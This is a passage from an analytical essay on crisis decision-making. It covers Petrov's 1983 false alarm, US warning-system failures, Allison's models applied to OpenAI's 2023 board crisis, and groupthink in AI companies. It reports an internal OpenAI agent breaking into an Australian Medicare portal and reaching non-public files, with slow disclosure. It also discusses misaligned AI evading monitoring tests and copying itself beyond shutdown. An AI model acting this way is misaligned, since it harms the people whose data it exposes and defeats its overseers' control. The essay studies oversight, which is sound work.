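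That night the satellite's viewing angle helped to cause a false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana. If there were high clouds over the base, they would have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, with little air above them to weaken it. As different clouds caught the sun, the system reported one launch after another. The clouds are an inference, but a Soviet investigation also blamed reflected sunlight. In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a satellite over the Atlantic that could watch the same missile fields from a second angle.

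Oko already had a poor record. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way. The military put the system on combat duty in 1982, although it still had faults. Podvig attributes the 1983 alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the sun.

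### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was covering for a sick colleague at the control centre south-west of Moscow. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". According to the Sun Journal, about 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked at him, and he ordered them over an intercom to get back to work.

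Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) begins by saying that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but the interview that follows describes this call. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. He told the BBC that he thought the odds of being right had been 50-50.

His main reason was the small number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive American strike, and he later said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

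Petrov also distrusted the system, which he thought had gone into service too soon. According to Chatham House, he had spent several weeks fixing faults in its main computer. Even the warning's "highest" rating made him suspicious, because a warning had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all so cleanly.

Finally, nobody else could confirm the attack. Other operators told Petrov they had seen no missiles, and bad weather prevented a visual check. This was the weakest of his reasons, because ground radars could not have detected even real missiles in the first minutes. Chatham House also writes that readings from other Oko satellites matched the warning. That is hard to reconcile with the account by Forden and colleagues, in which only one satellite was watching. If Chatham House is right, Petrov had more evidence for an attack than most accounts suggest.

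### How likely a real attack was

Bayes' theorem shows how much an alarm should change someone's mind. It combines how likely an attack was beforehand with how often the alarm sounds when there is an attack and when there is not. Nobody knows the true figures for 1983, so these are only illustrative:

- The chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000.
- An attack triggers the alarm 90 per cent of the time.
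- The system gives one false alarm per 1,000 nights.

Then:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

In ten million such nights, there would be 100 attacks, 90 of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alarms would be real, so the chance of a real attack given an alarm is about 0.9 per cent.

If only one real attack in 100 would show up as just five missiles, but half of all false alarms would, then about one of the 90 real alarms and about 5,000 of the false ones would fit that description. The chance of an attack falls to about 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,600. The five reports also came from the same instrument and were probably caused by the same sunlight, so they were not five independent pieces of evidence.

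The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Chance of attack, given the alarm | Chance of attack, given an alarm showing five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| The chance of an attack that night is 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.8% |
| The system gives one false alarm per 100 nights | 0.09% | 0.002% |
| Half of real attacks would show only five missiles | 0.9% | 0.9% |

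Petrov's distrust of the system belongs in the third row. His reasoning about the five missiles depended on his training being right about American plans. If the United States had been as likely to launch only a few missiles as a faulty computer was to report only a few, he could have learned nothing from the number. Under the original assumptions, his 50-50 estimate would make sense only if he had thought the chance of an attack that night was about 5 per cent before the siren sounded. He probably meant the figure as a description of how unsure he felt.

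A 0.9 per cent chance of an attack is still about 900 times higher than the chance before the alarm. That is a very good reason to wake people up and check, but 0.9 per cent is far too low to justify firing missiles.

### Podvig's case that Petrov did not prevent a war

In the popular version of the story, the Soviet Union would have fired its missiles if Petrov had confirmed the attack. This assumes a policy of launch on warning, which means firing once sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed.

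Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, disputes this. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), he argues that launch on warning was never the main Soviet plan. Soviet commanders intended to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The early-warning system could detect a massive attack, but its satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines and its radar coverage had gaps, so it was not good enough to support launch on warning. Commanders also expected a "period of tensions" before any nuclear war, lasting hours or days, in which they could make their forces harder to destroy. In the 1980s they began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but even then they would have waited for the first explosions on Soviet soil.

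Petrov was also far from the decision to launch. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, which had at least three levels above his centre: the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, they and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). He still admires Petrov for contradicting a computer that its designers were proud of.

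Podvig's account fits the design of the warning system better than the view of most Western observers at the time, who thought the Soviet Union did plan to launch on warning. They reasoned that it had put much of its nuclear force into land-based missiles that an American strike could destroy in their silos, so firing them early seemed the obvious way to use them. But the design of the warning system shows only what Soviet planners intended, and frightened leaders with a few minutes to decide might have done something else.

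### The tension of 1983

One reason the alarm could have led to nuclear retaliation is that in 1983 the people above Petrov were unusually ready to believe in an American attack. Yuri Andropov had set up an intelligence operation in 1981 to look for signs of a surprise strike, and by 1983 he was leading the country. If Soviet leaders thought an attack that night was 100 times more likely than the illustrative figures assume, the alarm alone would have raised their estimate to close to even odds. This is a better argument than Chatham House's claim that the alarm could "very easily" have led to retaliation. That claim is difficult to defend because Chatham House also accepts that the Soviet Union would probably have fired only once it was under attack.

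Three weeks earlier, several levels of command had failed to prevent a different mistake. Soviet controllers were tracking an American spy plane on radar when a Korean airliner crossed its path, and they began following the airliner instead. A fighter pilot reported that the plane had flashing lights, but still received an order to fire, and all 269 people on board died. This shows that a chain of command can pass a mistake along instead of catching it, though it does not refute Podvig, because shooting down one aircraft requires much less agreement than starting a nuclear war.

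That November, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. An American intelligence review quoted by the National Security Archive found that Soviet and allied forces moved nuclear weapons from storage to their units by helicopter. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, later concluded that Soviet leaders did think the situation was very dangerous. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis of the war scare, was more sceptical.

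The outcome also depended on luck. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles. Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed so few missiles, so a much larger number would have given him reason to believe it.

Podvig is probably right that confirming the alarm would not have started a war that night, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that it would have. Most of what we know about that night comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. Forden and colleagues infer from them that the General Staff may have called him for more information. We cannot learn from those interviews what the officers at the other end of the line thought, or what Andropov would have done if they had woken him to report a confirmed attack.

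### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had similar alarms a few years earlier and kept better records of them. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario somehow got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes screens showing an unmistakable all-out Soviet strike, so Petrov's rule that too few missiles suggested a false alarm would not have helped.

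Officers checked the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that staff had noticed contradictions within a minute and ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. Brown wanted to reassure Carter, and the National Security Archive gives a more worrying account, in which NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Investigators spent months studying the fault but never reproduced it exactly.

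The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Gates's story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates dates this to the middle of the night in November 1979. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have confused it with the next false alarm.

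The 1980 false alarm began at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. Screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, while staff telephoned NORAD and learned that it had detected nothing. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives three reasons why officers decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had been putting the digit 2 into routine messages that should have contained only zeros.

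These officers had plenty of practice. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Only four alarms went to the next level, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the highest level, which would have included the president.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, said that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse but the other side might notice it. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a defence official would not rule it out. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have been more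 dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 3 June a command plane in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Afterwards, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's reports against data directly from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews. The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open so that people could overrule a false display immediately.

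### One man's judgement or the layers around him

In the American cases, safety came mainly from the layers of checks. The faults were in computers that processed or passed on the warnings, so officers could check the sensors directly. Petrov could not do this, because the fault was in his sensor and the radars could not yet check it. For perhaps 15 minutes, the best available safeguard was a person who knew the system's weaknesses. After that, the radars would have shown nothing, and Podvig's account suggests that the Soviet leadership would have waited even longer. The layers probably made war unlikely in 1983 as well, but Petrov gave his superiors a good reason to doubt the alarm when they had no other.

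If Petrov's judgement was what mattered, an AI company needs people on duty who understand how its monitoring tools fail and who can contradict them without ruining their careers. Chatham House draws a similar lesson about keeping human oversight of automated systems. This safeguard is hard to rely on, though. Petrov was there by chance, and the army later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.

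Copying Petrov's conclusion would be a mistake with AI. In 1983, doubting the alarm was also the cautious choice, but dismissing an alarm about an AI system may leave a dangerous system running. In *AI 2027*, someone could have cited Petrov in favour of keeping Agent-4, since the probes that flagged it had a history of false alarms.

The starting odds are different too. Nobody has good grounds for thinking a new and very capable system has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misaligned. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance is 1 in 10, and that a test flags 90 per cent of misaligned systems and 10 per cent of sound ones. Half the alarms would then be real. A capable system might also learn to avoid setting off the test, which a missile cannot do, so the absence of an alarm would be less reassuring.

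If safety came from the layers, the company needs several sources of evidence that are unlikely to fail together. Five warnings from one monitoring tool may be no better than five glints from one satellite. The company also needs a quick response that it can easily reverse, as the bomber crews had. For example, it could suspend the system's access to its computers while people investigate. Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate the people who judge whether an attack is happening from those who decide how to respond. OpenBrain's committee did both jobs, and some of its members stood to lose power if they believed the warning.

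The Soviet leadership could wait for proof because enough of its missiles would have survived to retaliate. An AI company might not have that option if, by the time it had proof, its AI system had already copied itself to computers that the company could not shut down.

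## Allison's three models of a government decision, applied to AI

Kennedy's caution, a flight schedule that nobody had cancelled and the arguments among his advisers all affected what the United States did in October 1962. People who explain such events often settle on one kind of cause without noticing the choice. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) sets out three ways to explain a government's actions and applies each to Kennedy's blockade. Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999. According to *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* (Hood, 2020), Allison and Zelikow thought their analysis also applied to decisions in organisations facing unpredictable crises, which would include an AI company.

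### The three models

Allison asks the reader to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most viewers would assume one player was trying to win. But several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players might be bargaining over every move.

The rational actor model treats a government as one person with one set of goals, who lists the options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. An analyst using the model infers from a country's action that it had a goal the action served well. The model also predicts that a government becomes less likely to choose an option as its drawbacks increase.

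In the organisational model, a government is a loose collection of large organisations, each following procedures prepared in advance. Thousands of people could not act together without these procedures, but leaders are then limited to what their organisations already know how to do. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could order the Russian army to mobilise fully or not at all, because it had no workable plan for partial mobilisation. The best simple forecast is that an organisation will keep doing roughly what it is doing now.

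The bargaining model, which Allison called "bureaucratic politics", focuses on individual officials with different jobs and unequal power. Their jobs shape their positions, as in the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". The officials compromise, form alliances and misunderstand each other, and the result may be something none of them wanted. Allison thought that officials who admit to being unsure lose to those who sound certain, so officials take firm positions on questions they privately consider 51 to 49.

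### Why the Americans found the missiles on 14 October

A U-2 photographed the missile sites only on 14 October 1962, after the five-week pause in direct flights. Under each model, the delay has a different possible explanation.

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) defends the rational explanation of the pause in U-2 flights over western Cuba. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were becoming operational there, and on 9 September the Chinese Nationalists lost a U-2 over mainland China. The committee that planned reconnaissance flights began the pause the next day, because losing another plane might have brought international pressure to end the flights altogether. It had no firm evidence of offensive missiles to justify that risk. By 4 October it had more evidence and approved a flight.

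The organisational explanation is that the evidence moved slowly. A CIA agent saw the rear of a long-range missile on 12 September, but such reports usually took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. Refugees sent in thousands of stories, most of them wrong, and officials processed these in turn along with one true-sounding report that Castro's pilot had boasted of atomic weapons after a night's drinking. Shipping analysts recorded that two Soviet ships with very large hatches were riding high in the water, which meant a bulky but light cargo. Because they knew the Soviet Union was short of ships, they gave it no further thought. On 19 September the intelligence chiefs, who had seen only some of this evidence, concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the committee approved the flight, the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilot should make it.

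The bargaining explanation starts with the congressional elections that November. Kennedy's opponents were attacking him over Cuba, and he had publicly denied that it held any offensive missiles. John McCone, the CIA director, told him privately on 22 August that he suspected otherwise, but Kennedy took this as the view of a hawk. McCone then left for a month's honeymoon, during which he sent his deputy repeated telegrams about the missiles. The deputy knew that Kennedy had received the idea coldly and was reluctant to show the telegrams to anyone outside the agency. The committee changed its mind only after McCone came back and pressed for a flight.

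All three explanations can be true, because they partly cover different weeks. Fear of losing a plane explains much of the delay in September, but not why two agencies spent days arguing over the pilot after agreeing to the flight. However, Krasner calculates that the argument can account for only five of the ten days between approval and flight, and attributes the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

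### Krasner's objection and the problem of evidence

Krasner thought the organisational and bargaining models gave leaders an excuse. If presidents cannot control the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to punish them for what it does. He argued that Kennedy chose his own advisers, decided whose advice he heard and could overrule them all, as he did on 27 October when he refused to bomb the anti-aircraft site. Officials also often took positions that could not be predicted from their jobs. McNamara, for example, ran the Defense Department but argued against bombing. Routines also could not explain sudden changes of policy, such as President Nixon's visit to China in 1972.

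Allison's partial answer was that people bring "baggage" to their jobs, such as earlier experiences and strong convictions. This makes the bargaining model more realistic but less useful for prediction, because knowing someone's job is no longer enough. Krasner found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how leaders make them. Even a president who gave the crisis almost all his time had "exceptional difficulty in controlling events".

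The organisational model need not excuse anyone, though. A leader who knows that subordinates will follow their routines is responsible for finding out what those routines are and changing the dangerous ones.

Another complaint is that the models are too loose to test. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three and concluded that they needed "substantial reformulation". The problem is easiest to see in the bargaining model, which includes so many factors (jobs, personalities, friendships, political skill and plain mistakes) that an analyst can use it to explain almost any outcome afterwards. Allison admitted that his claims about organisations were only "tendencies", and he offered his three accounts of the blockade as sources of hypotheses, not as tests of them. That is a fair defence of the article, but it also means that anyone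 who applies the models to AI should say beforehand what evidence would count against them.

Allison, who relied on the public record and interviews with participants, also got some facts wrong. He wrote that Robert Kennedy looked for an alternative to bombing "from the outset" and that his alliance with McNamara and Sorensen did much to produce the blockade. The tapes show instead that on the first day Robert Kennedy suggested staging a pretext for war. Allison's rational account dismissed trading the American missiles in Turkey because the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions, but President Kennedy secretly offered that trade. Although the 1999 edition drew on much newer evidence, Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* found that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the conceptual problems unsolved.

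These errors weaken any claim that the Cuban case shows one model to be better than the others. The models can still be useful, since the distinctions between them can be sound even if the case used to illustrate them is flawed.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold its models. Under the company's charter, the board's main duty was to humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

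On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend the board discussed bringing Altman back, then appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors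 who had removed him.

On the rational actor model, the board was trying to carry out the charter throughout. The directors removed Altman because they could not supervise the company if they could not trust what its chief executive told them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they had kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it. When the staff threatened to leave, taking him back became the less damaging choice, because keeping him out would have moved OpenAI's people and much of its work to a company with no such charter. The model thus explains the reversal without any change of purpose, but the way the board handled the firing on the Friday remains puzzling. Directors who weighed consequences carefully should have expected the staff and Microsoft to react, and prepared an explanation that might have persuaded some of them.

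The organisational model helps with that puzzle. The directors had a simple procedure for dismissing a chief executive, a majority vote. They seem to have had no comparable plan for the days afterwards, and by Sunday night the company was on its second interim chief executive. Microsoft, by contrast, already had the money, the computers and a licence to use OpenAI's existing technology. But nobody's routines changed much between Friday and Tuesday, so the model does little to explain why the board gave way. Krasner's point about sudden changes also applies here.

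The bargaining model explains the reversal best. The directors had all the formal power, but the company was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. Many employees also held units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of these units to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for its products and could influence the outcome without a vote. In the compromise that followed, Altman got his job back but not, at first, his seat on the board, and he accepted an independent investigation.

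Employees may have signed for reasons besides money, such as loyalty to Altman, anger that nobody had explained the decision, or reluctance to be the one person who had not signed. All of these motives favored signing, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much the money mattered. It would help to know whether employees with little to gain from the sale signed as readily as those with a lot to gain. Sutskever's change of position is hard for the model to explain, because his job and financial interests were the same on Monday as on Friday.

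The dispute was not about a dangerous AI system either. The law firm that investigated found a breakdown in trust, and OpenAI's summary of its findings, published in March 2024, ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, so safety played some part. For a board that wants to stop a suspect AI, the most useful lesson is that people with no vote can undo a legally valid decision, as they did here in five days.

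### The Medicare portal in June 2026

OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a public website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

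| Stage | Time taken | How well routines explain it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Well. The security team found it in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia | At least 29 days | Unclear |
| From the email to someone noticing it | Almost 36 hours | Well. Staff checked that inbox in a daily sweep |
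| From then until the prime minister's office knew | About 8 days | Partly. A weekend passed, and technical staff first confirmed the flaw |

The choice of inbox probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI's security team wrote to an address where members of the public report weaknesses in Services Australia's computers, and described what had happened as a "security vulnerability". Researchers normally report bugs this way, and staff at Services Australia followed their normal practice of checking whether the bug was real. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had exploited the weakness, and neither organisation seems to have had a routine for that. The National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute also did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

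Routines explain the month before the email less well. OpenAI's staff may have been working through a long list of incidents in order. They may have disagreed about whether to disclose this one, or the company may have decided that waiting was in its interest. The Australian documents can't show which explanation is right, because they come mostly from the government's side, but OpenAI's records of other incidents from the same review could. If trivial and embarrassing incidents took equally long to disclose, a slow routine is the likely cause, whereas if the embarrassing ones took longer, somebody was probably holding them back.

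There was also bargaining over publicity. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. When it became public in late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Krasner would probably have approved of his complaining to the chief executive. Whoever wrote the email may have followed the usual procedure, but the company's leaders were responsible for not having a better one.

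### Three predictions about a vote to stop

Suppose a committee has to decide whether to stop using an AI system that may be misaligned. On the rational actor model, its members compare the expected harm from continuing with the losses from stopping, and their votes change when the evidence or those losses change. On the organisational model, the committee picks from the plans that staff have already prepared. If the only plans are a complete shutdown and carrying on as usual, the committee will probably carry on, because that requires nobody to do anything new. On the bargaining model, the result depends largely on the members' jobs and alliances, and tends to be a compromise. The researchers who raised the alarm are at a disadvantage, because if they describe ambiguous evidence honestly, they sound less certain than their opponents.

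The 6 to 4 vote in *AI 2027* looks most like bargaining, but the vote is fictional, so it cannot count as evidence. The table shows how the three models' predictions would differ if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

| Change | Rational actor model | Organisational model | Bargaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence of misalignment gets stronger | More votes to stop | Little change until a test result crosses a limit set in advance | Members who depend on the system move least |
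| The nearest rival falls six months further behind | More votes to stop | Little change | Opponents of stopping find another argument |
| Engineers prepare a way to suspend only the riskiest uses | The committee chooses it only if it is better than the alternatives | The committee becomes much more likely to choose it | It becomes the obvious compromise |
| Two outside scientists replace two executives | Little change, if they know the same facts | Little change | The vote may go the other way |

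A single vote could not show which of these predictions is right, but several votes by the same committee, or similar decisions at different companies, might. It would help if, before the discussion, every member privately wrote down the chance that the system is misaligned and what the company should do. If the estimates follow people's jobs, their interests are already affecting how they read the evidence. If the estimates are similar but the recommendations differ, the members disagree about how much a pause would cost or whose losses matter. One member who, like McNamara, departed from the position their job would predict would not refute the bargaining model, but a committee full of such members would.

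The two OpenAI cases suggest also looking at what happens before and after the committee meets. In 2023 the important bargaining happened after the vote, so a committee that decides to stop should expect staff, investors and business partners to try to reverse the decision. In 2026 up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team had a record of what its agent had done. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's progress every week. At that pace, a 54-day delay would allow more than seven years of progress before the committee had anything to discuss.

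Members would have to write down their estimates at the time. Participants in the Cuban missile crisis spoke to Allison and other writers within a few years of it, but their accounts of who had wanted what still conflicted with the recordings of the meetings.

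## Groupthink and dissent in crisis groups and AI companies

Asking committee members to write down their estimates privately is useful partly because people who doubt a plan often keep quiet once their colleagues seem to agree. The psychologist Irving Janis studied this problem in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972, revised 1982), using "groupthink" to mean a cohesive group's tendency to move towards agreement instead of testing its options. Groupthink is now a common explanation for failed decisions, but the evidence for the theory is mixed.

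### What Janis proposed

Janis saw cohesion as the main condition for groupthink, because people who value belonging to a group do not want to spoil it by quarrelling. But he thought cohesion did harm only in combination with other conditions. One was poor organisation, in which the group has little contact with outsiders, no methodical way to compare options, and a leader who announces a preference early. Another was stress, especially when the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

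He listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume they are morally right. They explain away warnings together and see their opponents as too evil to negotiate with or too weak to resist. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome information.

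As a result, the group considers too few options and does not examine the risks of the one it prefers. It seeks little expert advice, notices mainly the facts that support its preference, never reconsiders ideas it rejected early and makes no plan for failure.

Most of Janis's remedies make disagreement easier. The leader should withhold their opinion at first and ask everyone for criticism. Separate teams should work on the same question, outside experts should challenge the group, and someone should argue the opposite case at each meeting. After a provisional decision, the group should meet again to hear any remaining doubts.

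### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

Much of the theory's appeal comes from one comparison. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured almost 1,200. If the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to escape to mountains about 80 miles away, across a swamp.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had opposed the plan in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy had taken him aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and not to push the matter further. Janis cited Robert Kennedy's intervention as an example of mindguarding.

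Rusk, McNamara and Bundy took part in the 1961 Bay of Pigs discussions and then served in the ExComm in 1962. Janis argued that the same people could hardly have become cleverer in 18 months, so the difference had to come from how they worked together. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy encouraged more open argument, and he stayed away from some of the ExComm's meetings.

The comparison is suggestive, but more than the procedure changed between 1961 and 1962. Kennedy had replaced the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the remaining advisers had learned to distrust confident military plans. In 1961 they were judging a scheme the CIA had begun under the previous president, while in 1962 they drew up the options themselves. Janis also assessed both decisions knowing that the first had ended badly and the second well, and the second ended well largely because Khrushchev gave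 way.

Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations, re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records released since Janis wrote. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), he argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained the decision better than group pressure did. A new president who cancelled an operation against Castro risked looking weak.

The favourable view of the ExComm has critics too. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the group relied throughout on the false premise that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba as part of a plan against West Berlin. She also says the White House punished people who argued against the consensus, and gives Adlai Stevenson as her example.

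The advisers could have made the same mistake about Khrushchev's motive without groupthink. They had the same intelligence reports and the same recent experience of threats to Berlin, so each could have reached the wrong answer alone. An adviser who doubted the Berlin theory but kept quiet would be evidence of groupthink. Instead, members mentioned another motive aloud and nobody followed it up, which looks more like poor analysis than fear of speaking.

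The treatment of Stevenson is better evidence of pressure. On 17 October he wrote to President Kennedy that missile bases anywhere were negotiable before the United States started anything. When he proposed concessions three days later, some of those present reacted angrily, although Robert Kennedy, who disagreed with him, later called him courageous. That December the *Saturday Evening Post* printed an unnamed official's remark that "Adlai wanted a Munich". The article appeared too late to affect the ExComm's discussions, but future advisers could see from it what they might suffer for recommending a compromise. Stevenson's dissent still had some use, since half of his proposal ended up in the president's secret deal.

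### How the theory has done in tests

Janis chose and described his own cases, so he could have picked out the details that fitted his theory. Philip Tetlock and four colleagues checked this in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992). Raters read historians' accounts of the decisions and sorted 100 statements about how each group worked, from the least to the most accurate. Their descriptions broadly matched Janis's. Among Janis's conditions for groupthink, poor organisation and procedure predicted its symptoms, but cohesion and stress did not.

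Tetlock and colleagues studied only a few cases, and the historians they relied on knew how each decision had turned out. Someone who knows a plan failed may look harder for signs that the planners silenced their critics.

Experiments avoid that problem. Matie Flowers (1977) gave teams a school staffing crisis to solve and trained their leaders either to push a solution early or to encourage discussion. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. It made no difference whether members already knew each other. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that teams discussed fewer options under directive leaders. But in her study, members of less cohesive teams kept more of their doubts to themselves, the opposite of what Janis predicted. People may find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust.

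One set of experiments found a larger role for cohesion. In 1992, Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues used group names and badges to make some groups more cohesive, and threatened some with public embarrassment if they did badly. Groups that were both cohesive and threatened did worse than groups that were only one or the other. Threatened groups did better when they were given an excuse for failure, such as distracting music. The researchers concluded that members had been protecting the group's image instead of solving the problem.

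| Condition | Historical cases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Did not predict the symptoms | Little harm alone, some in combination with a threat |
| Directive leader | Supported, as part of poor procedure | Supported, since teams discuss fewer options |
| Isolation and lack of method | Supported, as part of poor procedure | Few tests |
| Stress or threat | Did not predict the symptoms | Some harm in combination with cohesion |

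Two reviews in 1998 drew somewhat different lessons from this record. James Esser, in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, thought that the theory had led to useful research, but that support for its separate claims was uneven and especially weak for the claim about cohesion. Turner and Pratkanis, in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, stressed that few studies had tested the theory and that researchers had rarely found the full pattern. They warned that accepting the theory regardless of the evidence was a kind of conformity.

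Experiments on groupthink may understate its danger, because students who spend an hour on an invented problem have little to lose by disagreeing. Even so, the best-supported advice is to improve how the group makes decisions and keep the leader from speaking first. There is much less reason to worry about a group merely because its members like each other.

### The conditions inside AI companies

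Staff at frontier AI companies often share a strong sense of mission. Dario Amodei wrote, in an essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Mowshowitz worries a little that candidates may praise these practices to seem a good cultural fit, which would make staff look more alike in their views than they are. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 still wrote that its mission had been "central to our lives".

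Both companies also have prominent chief executives who co-founded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said publicly in September that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. If Janis was right about leaders who state a preference early, Anthropic's staff may now find it harder to argue for speed. They may also find it harder to argue that the company should not build such systems at all, because Amodei's strategy assumes that careful builders can make the risks small. That assumption could go unexamined, as the Berlin theory did, although some employees have openly challenged it.

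Rivalry between AI companies closely matches Janis's description of stress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. An employee who accepts this comparison has little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's and may see no point in objecting.

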